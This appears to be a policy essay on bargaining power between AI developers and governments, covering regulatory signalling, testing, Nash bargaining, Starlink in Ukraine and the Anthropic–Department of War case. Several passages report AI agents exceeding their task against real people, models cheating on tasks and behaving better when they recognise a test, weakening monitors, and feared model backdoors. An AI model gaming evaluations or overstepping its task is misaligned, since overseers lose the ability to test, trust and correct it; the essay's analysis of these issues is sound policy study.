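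The dividing line is at 0.5 + 2*b*, where *b* is the firm's bias, here 0.1. As the bias grows, the line moves up and the firm says "above" less often. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches 1, so the firm would always say "below" and the regulator would learn nothing. With a bias of 0.01, the firm could credibly distinguish seven levels of strictness.

With a bias of 0.1, the average losses depend on who sets the rule and what they know:

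| Who sets the rule | Regulator's average loss | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator, knowing nothing (it picks 0.5) | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| The regulator, after hearing "above" or "below" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The firm | 0.010 | 0 |
| The regulator, after checking the facts | 0 | 0.010 |

If the right rule is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and a firm always prefers one that is 0.1 too lax, the regulator does better to let the firm write the rule than to hear its advice and then decide. The firm's rule is slightly lax, but it fits the facts. The economist Wouter Dessein developed this point in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). It offers an innocent explanation of why a regulator might adopt an industry's own standards, since officials who know little may reasonably prefer a slightly biased rule to a badly informed one. If the firm's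 bias exceeds about 0.29, however, the regulator would do better to ignore the firm and pick 0.5.

The firm also gains if the regulator can check the facts, because its average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.010. A firm that expects officials to distrust it therefore has a selfish reason to let testers examine its models. But it has to commit to this before it knows the results, because once it learns that a model needs strict rules, it may prefer the regulator to stay ignorant.

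AI firms speak to more than one audience, which makes their statements harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The claim looks credible because a firm that wants lax rules has reason not to exaggerate how dangerous its model is. But investors could also read it as evidence that the model is extraordinarily capable, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both courting investors at the time.

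Outsiders can verify some of the firms' claims, so governments need not take them on trust. The cryptography post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack, a more subtle speed-up, is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. A regulator with a few good experts could check many such claims, but it would have much more trouble with a claim that a model will never help a terrorist, because no single demonstration can establish it.

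### Testing a model that suspects a test

Officials who do not want to rely on the firm can test the model themselves, as AISI does, but this has its own risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing. A government tester can run into the same problems as a developer, and it learns less about new models while it solves them.

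A more basic difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and Anthropic has looked for this effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company does not know or has not said.

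An outside experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. But if the pattern were general, a model would cheat about a fifth as often in an official test that it recognised as it does elsewhere.

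Developers face this problem as well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, in which another AI model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and stops the agent before it does harm. AISI's tests suggest that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The idea that a model is a "black box" even to its makers also came up in Anthropic's court case against the US Department of War.

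None of this alone gives the developer a negotiating advantage, but the developer has far more records than officials do of how its models behave in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. If test results become less reliable, those records become more valuable, and the developer's knowledge advantage over officials who can only run tests grows.

### How governments regulate drugs and aircraft

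On one view, the knowledge gap between AI firms and governments is ordinary, and officials need only the right institutions. Governments regulate many things they could not make. Drug regulators could not invent most of the medicines they approve, and aviation authorities could not build an airliner.

Drug regulation shows how a state can regulate an industry that knows more than it does. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration, through clinical trials, that the medicine is safe and effective for a stated use. If the evidence is unclear, the agency refuses approval, so the company has a strong reason to reduce the agency's ignorance. The agency also does not need to know why a medicine works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations before anyone could explain well how they work.

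Aviation is a less comforting example, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of experience and many engineers and still did not learn a decisive fact about the Boeing 737 MAX in time. While developing the aircraft, Boeing gave an automatic flight-control system more power to push the nose down. The system could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, but the safety analysis Boeing had submitted to the FAA gave a limit of 0.6 degrees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. The FAA did have the power to act after the crashes, and kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months.

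AI may be harder to regulate through testing than nuclear power, aviation or medicine. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that testing regimes modelled on those fields assume that regulators can specify and contain the risks in advance. A blood-pressure drug has a stated purpose, and a trial can measure whether it lowers blood pressure. A frontier model writes essays, tutors children and looks for flaws in software, and its customers keep finding new uses. A regulator could approve particular uses, such as reading X-rays, but that would not cover what a hacker could do with the same model.

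Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. A drug may go through years of trials, but the molecule stays the same afterwards, so the evidence remains useful for decades. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a two-year trial of a model would mostly produce evidence about a product that customers no longer use.

Unlike drugs, some products can detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and US regulators forced the company to admit the deception in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas a language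 model can recognise a test without anyone programming it to. Officials can check for this in a similar way, by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. For a hosted model, they would need access to the developer's records, which may require a disclosure law.

Officials can regulate AI without matching the firms' expertise, but they would need more frequent tests than drug regulators do, and more evidence from ordinary use. They could also copy the drug regulators' rule of refusing approval when the evidence is unclear. Critics of the stricter US drug laws of 1962 complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful medicines from patients, and a similar rule for AI would delay useful models too. The government would also have to do without the best available models while an adversary might be using them.

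## What sets bargaining power between an AI firm and a state

Bargaining power depends heavily on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if the two don't reach an agreement. So a government that knows less than its supplier can still get good terms if it can manage without that supplier.

### Splitting the gain from an agreement

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational parties would divide a gain that they can only produce together. He listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating parties in identical positions equally. The only rule that meets all his conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. If the parties can pay each other, each gets its outside option plus half of the gain from agreement.

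Suppose a firm's model is worth 100 to an agency and costs the firm nothing extra to supply. A rival's model would be worth 80 to the agency after paying for it. Agreement with the firm then creates a gain of 20. The two sides split this gain equally at a price of 10, which leaves the agency with 90. At a price of 5, the firm would gain 5 and the agency 15, and the product of their gains would be 75 instead of 100.

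| Situation | State's outside option | Firm's outside option | Gain from agreement | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model is worth 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| The best rival's model is worth 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| A rival's model is worth 80, and the state can impose a loss of 30 for refusal | 80 | −30 | 50 | −5 |
| A rival's model is worth 80, and another customer would pay the firm 15 for the same computing power | 80 | 15 | 5 | 17.5 |

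A result of −5 means that the firm accepts a deal on which it loses 5, perhaps by supplying the model free and paying for the staff who install it. It agrees because it would lose 30 by refusing.

If V is the model's value to the state, S is the value of the state's outside option and F is the value of the firm's, the firm gets ½ × (V − S + F). The price the state pays the firm therefore falls by 5 points for every 10 points the state adds to its own outside option or takes off the firm's.

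A threat helps the state only if carrying it out would hurt the firm more than the state. If punishing the firm also cost the state 30, the state's outside option would fall from 80 to 50, and the price would go back up to 10, the same as with no threat.

The other side must also believe the threat. Nash's sequel, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, models the negotiation itself. In the version published in 1953, each side first commits to a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail, whereas real firms and governments can back down.

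Splitting the gain equally is also an assumption. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that if two sides take turns making offers, the more patient one gets more, which puts an army buying in the middle of a war at a disadvantage. Suppose each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 1% for the firm and 5% for the agency. If the firm makes the first offer, it gets about 84% of the gain. With a poor rival worth 20, the firm's price would be 67, compared with 40 under an equal split.

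### Rivals, lock-in and other customers

Rival suppliers are the state's best protection as long as the leading models are similar. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. For ordinary office work, the agency is probably close to the case where the rival's model is worth 80. If one firm pulled far ahead, the agency would move toward the case where the rival's model is worth 20.

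A rival firm strengthens a state's bargaining position only if it accepts terms that the first firm refuses. If every leading developer refuses to let its model select targets, a military that wants that use has no outside option, however many good models are on sale. But when Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon could turn to other companies.

Lock-in can undo the benefit an agency gets from competition between suppliers. If switching costs the agency 60, a rival's model worth 80 is worth only 20 after that cost, and the firm's price rises from 10 to 40. So the agency should be willing to spend up to 30 in advance to keep its data and software portable. But the official who would have to find that money this year may have left by the time the contract comes up for renewal, when the agency would see the saving.

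The firm's other customers strengthen its position, especially while computing power is scarce. If other buyers would pay more than 20 for the capacity, the firm and the agency have no deal to make, because the firm does better selling to them and the agency does better with the rival.

### Hold-up in both directions

Hold-up means exploiting an investment that the other side cannot undo. Suppose a model is worth 100 to an agency, but only after the agency spends 60 rebuilding its systems around it, for a net gain of 40. Once the agency has spent the 60, no other model fits its systems, and it has to bargain with the firm over the full 100. If they split that equally, the firm gets 50 and the agency ends up with 50 − 60 = −10. An agency that foresees this won't start the project, and the firm loses too, so the firm has a reason to promise a price before the agency invests.

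A dispute between SpaceX and the Pentagon resembles this. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, a Reuters investigation by Jeans, reports that the US military was guiding cheap attack drones over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, when it went to war with Iran in February 2026. Within weeks, SpaceX executives argued that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000. Pentagon officials replied that the higher price was a monthly fee meant for aircraft, whereas these drones used the connection for minutes or hours. The Pentagon paid anyway, almost doubling the cost of a $30,000 drone.

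Musk and a Pentagon spokesman both said the report was wrong, but neither gave details. If it is accurate, the Pentagon had a contract that did not make clear which price applied to a single-use drone. The Pentagon was also in a hurry and had no comparable supplier.

States can also hold up firms. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between mining companies and their host governments. Before a company builds a mine, it can demand generous terms because it could go elsewhere. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, so the government can rewrite the terms. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines that year. A data centre is almost as hard to move as a mine, and a firm with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's has a great deal to lose if a government changes the terms.

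### How trade dependence becomes political power

A party can use another's dependence on it for political ends, as well as to get a better price. Albert Hirschman studied how states do this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Akimitsu summarises the idea, a large state steers trade toward smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought farm produce from south-eastern Europe on generous terms. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Losing this trade would have badly damaged Bulgaria's economy but barely affected Germany's. The Bulgarian government knew this, so Germany could gain influence without making a threat.

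In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. This could be the first step in Hirschman's sequence, in which good terms create a dependence that the seller uses later. Low introductory prices are also common in software sales. With several firms making similar offers, an agency could try them all and avoid depending on any of them.

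The US government is also in a much stronger position than Bulgaria was. SpaceX gets about 20% of its revenue from the government, by Jeans's account, and losing that revenue would hurt the company badly. But one of Jeans's interviewees, a defence analyst, thought SpaceX's many other customers still gave it more leverage than a traditional arms maker has.

### What each side can use

The state's main instruments are these:

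| Instrument | How the state can use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buy from a rival, or write conditions into contracts | The firm may earn little from the state |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Order a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders | Lawyers dispute whether it can force a developer to retrain a model or offer a product it does not sell |
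| Export controls | Require a licence for foreign sales | They also hurt allies and help foreign rivals |
| Antitrust | Block a merger, or sue to break up the firm | Speed: the government sued AT&T in 1974 and the break-up came in 1984 |
| Permits | Delay or speed up data centres and power lines | Delay also holds back national AI capacity |

The firm has instruments of its own:

| Instrument | How the firm can use it | What limits it |
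|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Cut off a hosted model | Lost revenue and trust; it does not work on a delivered model |
| Relocation | Move staff or new investment abroad | Existing data centres cannot move, and the home state may forbid the export of model weights |
| Early access | Choose which agencies or countries get an unreleased model | The state can demand a say |
| Structural power | None needed, since officials hold back for fear of losing investment or falling behind China | Officials may stop believing the danger is real |

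Either side can combine several forms of pressure. Akimitsu cites Clayton and colleagues (2026), who model how a dominant state gets larger concessions by coordinating threats across many economic relationships. A government that buys a firm's models, licenses its exports and approves its power supply can threaten to withhold all three at once, as long as its agencies cooperate.

The state can also remove some of the firm's options before a dispute begins. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that US officials were drafting procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights to any lawful government use. A vendor that signed would lose the legal right to withdraw its model, but it could still cut off access if it hosted the model itself.

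The US government has taken over part of AI firms' decision about who gets early access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide which organisations could use their most advanced cyber models, but by July 2026 the government had to approve their partner lists, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disputed this.

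Advice from outside the industry can add to the firms' structural power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the leading developers "indispensable partners" for states and warns that overstepping in this relationship would slow innovation. An official who accepts this may drop a rule before any company objects. If Segal is right, that is a sensible judgement about the national interest, but the firms still benefit from it.

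### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's Starlink for communications and drone control since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage for an attack on Russian warships in Crimea because he feared a nuclear response. SpaceX had no military contract at the time and was supplying terminals for free (Fortune, 2023), so the refusal broke no promise to the Pentagon.

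Reuters later reported that Musk had gone further that month and ordered staff to cut the service over areas that Ukraine was trying to retake. Surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). In March 2024, Musk had already denied doing any such thing. The decision was reportedly his, though Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (2025) notes that some US officials had shared the fear of escalation.

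Musk had less success getting the Pentagon to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. In October 2022 he threatened to stop funding the service, which he said had cost $80 million so far. The Pentagon said it was talking to SpaceX but also looking at other options. *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022) reported that Musk gave way a day later. The Pentagon did start paying in 2023. By December 2024 its contracts gave 3,000 terminals in Ukraine access to Starshield, a more secure military version of the service, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024).

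SpaceX can also choose who uses Starlink. In early 2026 it drew up a list of approved Ukrainian users and shut out Russian forces, who had been using the service too. *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* cites a person involved who said the list took about a day to program.

*Fears that Ukraine will lose Starlink are back* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said on 11 October 2026 that SpaceX would not cut Ukraine off because it earned too much there. Within days, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starlink connection when flying at high speed. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* described them stopping in mid-flight and falling from the sky. Ukrainian officials said SpaceX had imposed a speed limit without warning, disrupting air defences during daily Russian attacks. The service returned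 to normal on 24 October.

Nobody has established who ordered the limit. Musk admitted restricting the civilian service, saying Ukraine had breached its terms by using it for attacks, but insisted that the US government controls Starshield. Ukrainian officials replied that existing restrictions made such attacks impossible, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Two US officials and a Western one told Reuters that the Starshield order came from inside the White House. The administration denied that President Trump had made such a request, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (2026). Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil facilities.

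If Musk gave the order, a businessman changed the course of a war for more than a week. If the White House gave it, the government acted through the company and could then deny responsibility. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, argues that concentrated private power distorts a democracy's foreign relations as well as its domestic politics. Either version of the October events would be an example, and in both, Beskrestnov was wrong to count only the revenue that SpaceX would lose.

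The cut-off also harmed the supplier in the longer term. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) report in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that by December, Ukraine was finding ways around Starlink and its NATO allies wanted their own alternatives. A government would probably find it easier to replace a hosted AI model than a network of roughly 10,000 satellites, since several firms sell similar models. But a developer could limit certain uses of a model while leaving the rest of the service running, much as SpaceX did with its terminals.

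### Who gains inside the state

A vendor's system can also shift power among the people who make up the state, because work that once passed through many officials now passes through software that a few people configure. The bargaining model leaves out this effect because it treats the state as a single party.

Career civil servants probably have the most to lose. Their influence comes from their expertise and from their ability to object, delay, leak or resign. Suppose an improper order needs the help of 50 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If software replaces all but five of them, it falls to about 10%. Officials influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but there would still be fewer people who could object. A vendor might refuse in their place, but nobody elected or appointed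 it to do that.

The executive branch signs most of the state's AI contracts and can usually decide how its agencies use the systems, so it gains power if it controls those systems. It gains much less if the vendor can overrule it, as the Pentagon may have found with Starlink.

A legislature may learn late about the executive's dealings with a firm. In 2023 the Pentagon would not disclose the terms or cost of its Starlink contract, citing operational security. After the October 2026 restrictions on Starlink, nine senators from both parties had to ask the Pentagon's inspector general whether the department or its contractors had contributed to them. Even so, Zelensky thanked members of Congress for helping to restore the service. AI might also help legislators oversee an agency if the law gave them access to its logs, since software can record every decision and a model can help a small staff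 search the records.

A court's power relative to a vendor depends on how much the court trusts the vendor's system. In Britain, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud and similar offences after Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing. Judges presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the defendants had no access to that evidence. The judges kept their formal authority, but in practice their decisions depended largely on the software's output. The High Court found in 2019 that the system had serious faults, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

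The armed forces gain speed and reach but take on the vendor's weaknesses. Jeans reports that a Starlink outage left uncrewed boats drifting at sea during US Navy tests in 2025. Civilian leaders may also be able to bypass generals by directing operations through a contractor, though the evidence on the October restrictions is too unclear to count as an example.

### States without a frontier developer

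Most governments have to bargain with a foreign firm and also depend on that firm's government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives an example. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and international access to Fable returned only on 1 July.

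Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos access to institutions in 15 partner countries. The firm wanted to supply the model and the allies wanted to use it, but a third party stopped them.

The bargaining model can include the firm's home government as a third party. If a foreign state's best alternative is worth 20 and the frontier model is worth 100, a deal creates a gain of 80. If the state and the firm split that gain equally, the state ends up with 20 + 40 = 60. If the home government must also consent and takes an equal third of the gain, the foreign state gets only 20 + 26.7 = 46.7. The home government might take its share as trade concessions or diplomatic support.

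The US government faces no such third party. It has several leading developers under its jurisdiction and can threaten any of them with every instrument on its list. In June it used one of those instruments, export controls, against a firm, which complied at once.

For other states, the outside option is often an open-weight model. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". That gap is still wide for some cyber tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models, with their safeguards disabled, did so for about 20 of the flaws. The outside option would get worse if China stopped its companies from publishing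 new models.

Some smaller states have another kind of leverage. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that no organisation controls the whole chain from computing to the finished application. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, have suppliers that every AI firm needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect such positions to give the most leverage if AI advances quickly and the frontier premium is large. But a Dutch ban on exporting chip-making machines would badly hurt the company that makes them, and in Nash's model a state gains nothing from a threat that would hurt it as much as its opponent.

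A state can also pay for an alternative before it needs one. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that many states can do the same for frontier AI, because the cost of training the leading models at least doubles every year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They think more states could afford to run open-weight models on their own computers and negotiate guarantees of access to better ones.

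### What the model leaves out

Nash's rule assumes that each side can weigh every outcome against every other, so that enough of one thing makes up for the loss of another. Some parties will not make such trades. A developer may refuse to let its model kill without human approval, whatever it is offered in return, and a government may refuse on principle to let a vendor overrule it on what is lawful. If both are sincere, they may fail to agree even though a deal on everything else would benefit them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are sincere, because claiming a principle can also help a party in bargaining. The best evidence of sincerity is that a party has given up something valuable to keep to its principle.

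The model also covers only one negotiation, but firms and governments deal with each other for years while others watch. A threat that lowers a price from 10 to −5 saves the state 15 once, but it may deter other firms from building anything specially for the government. Suppliers have reputations to protect too. After the October restrictions in Ukraine, one unhappy ally said, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it" (Tucker, 2026, *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*).

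Finally, the example assumes that both sides know the model is worth 100. An agency that suspects the firm of exaggerating might value the model at 70, choose a rival's model worth 80, and miss a gain of 20. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller each have private information about what a deal is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal. The two sides may also disagree about danger. If a developer says that its model is too unreliable to choose targets, a general may suspect that the objection is political. Testing the model together might settle that disagreement, but a lower price would not.

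## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) could not agree on terms for a model that both wanted the military to use. The department then carried out a threat that could have cost the company billions of dollars, and Anthropic sued. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts.

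### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

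Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to include "any lawful use" in every AI contract.

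Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave officials technical and moral reasons for refusing. He said Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also argued publicly for limits, in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview in February, and repeatedly offered in private to help the department move to another supplier.

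Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the two limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

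On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

### The designation and the ban

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the War Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth told the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this order would prevent an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude even to answer customers' emails.

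The written justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, produced a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

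Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) told one of the courts that it did not receive the determination under the second law until 19 March.

The early rulings were split. On 26 March Lin suspended the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation challenged in her court. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. As MeriTalk reported, this left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

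### What each side controlled

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov to the department, and the district court found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a copy once the department had installed it.

| Stage | Anthropic | War Department and its contractors |
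|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Trained the model and wrote the usage policy | Tested each new model with cloud providers, and decided whether to install it |
| In use | Could not see the department's prompts | Ran the model and decided what to ask it |
| Monitoring | Could not see the risk scores that the system recorded | Held the records; the monitoring could not block anything |
| Updates | Could train and offer a replacement | Could decline the replacement and keep the old model |

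The two prohibitions were therefore promises in a contract. If the department had broken them, Anthropic would probably not have known unless somebody told it. Even then, it could only have complained, gone to court or withheld its next model.

However, a developer keeps some influence over a model after delivery, because the effects of training remain. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes Claude's "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic trains it to follow, including balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse a surveillance task that the contract allowed, and neither the company nor the department could turn off the refusal remotely.

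### The argument from opacity

The government's case changed as the evidence came in. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivering it.

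This argument depends on models being hard to inspect. Officials can read ordinary software line by line if they have the source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what they do just by reading them. Michael called Claude a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors. If testing cannot rule these out, the buyer has to trust the supplier, and the department said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

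Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers tested every new version of Claude on tasks like those the military planned to give it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage. Lin also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Replacing Claude with a rival's model would therefore leave the department with another opaque model and change only which company's intentions it had to rely on.

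Two of the three judges in Washington took the problem more seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted.

Lin may be too confident in testing. She ruled on the evidence before her, but frontier models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. However, this is a reason to distrust every supplier's model, so it does not justify the government's exclusion of one supplier.

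The argument from trust also creates a problem for free speech. If officials cannot inspect a model, they have to rely more on its maker's public statements to judge the maker's intentions, and they could treat almost any criticism of the government as a sign of risk. When Lin asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

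### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation. The government also admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

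Lin also found procedural faults. The department gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, although the company could easily have corrected the mistake about shutting Claude down. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but the record contained only a statement that none were available. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who wrote the memo, was responsible for research and engineering.

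However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the other designation. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic had admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation overseas, which left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

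The two courts described some of the same events very differently. One was Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. By Lin's account, the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Another was a conversation with a software vendor in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in the operation. Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object, and nothing in the record showed that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation.

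The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference in outcome.

| | District court (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on information technology that agencies buy |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
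| Why the department acted | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the designation | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

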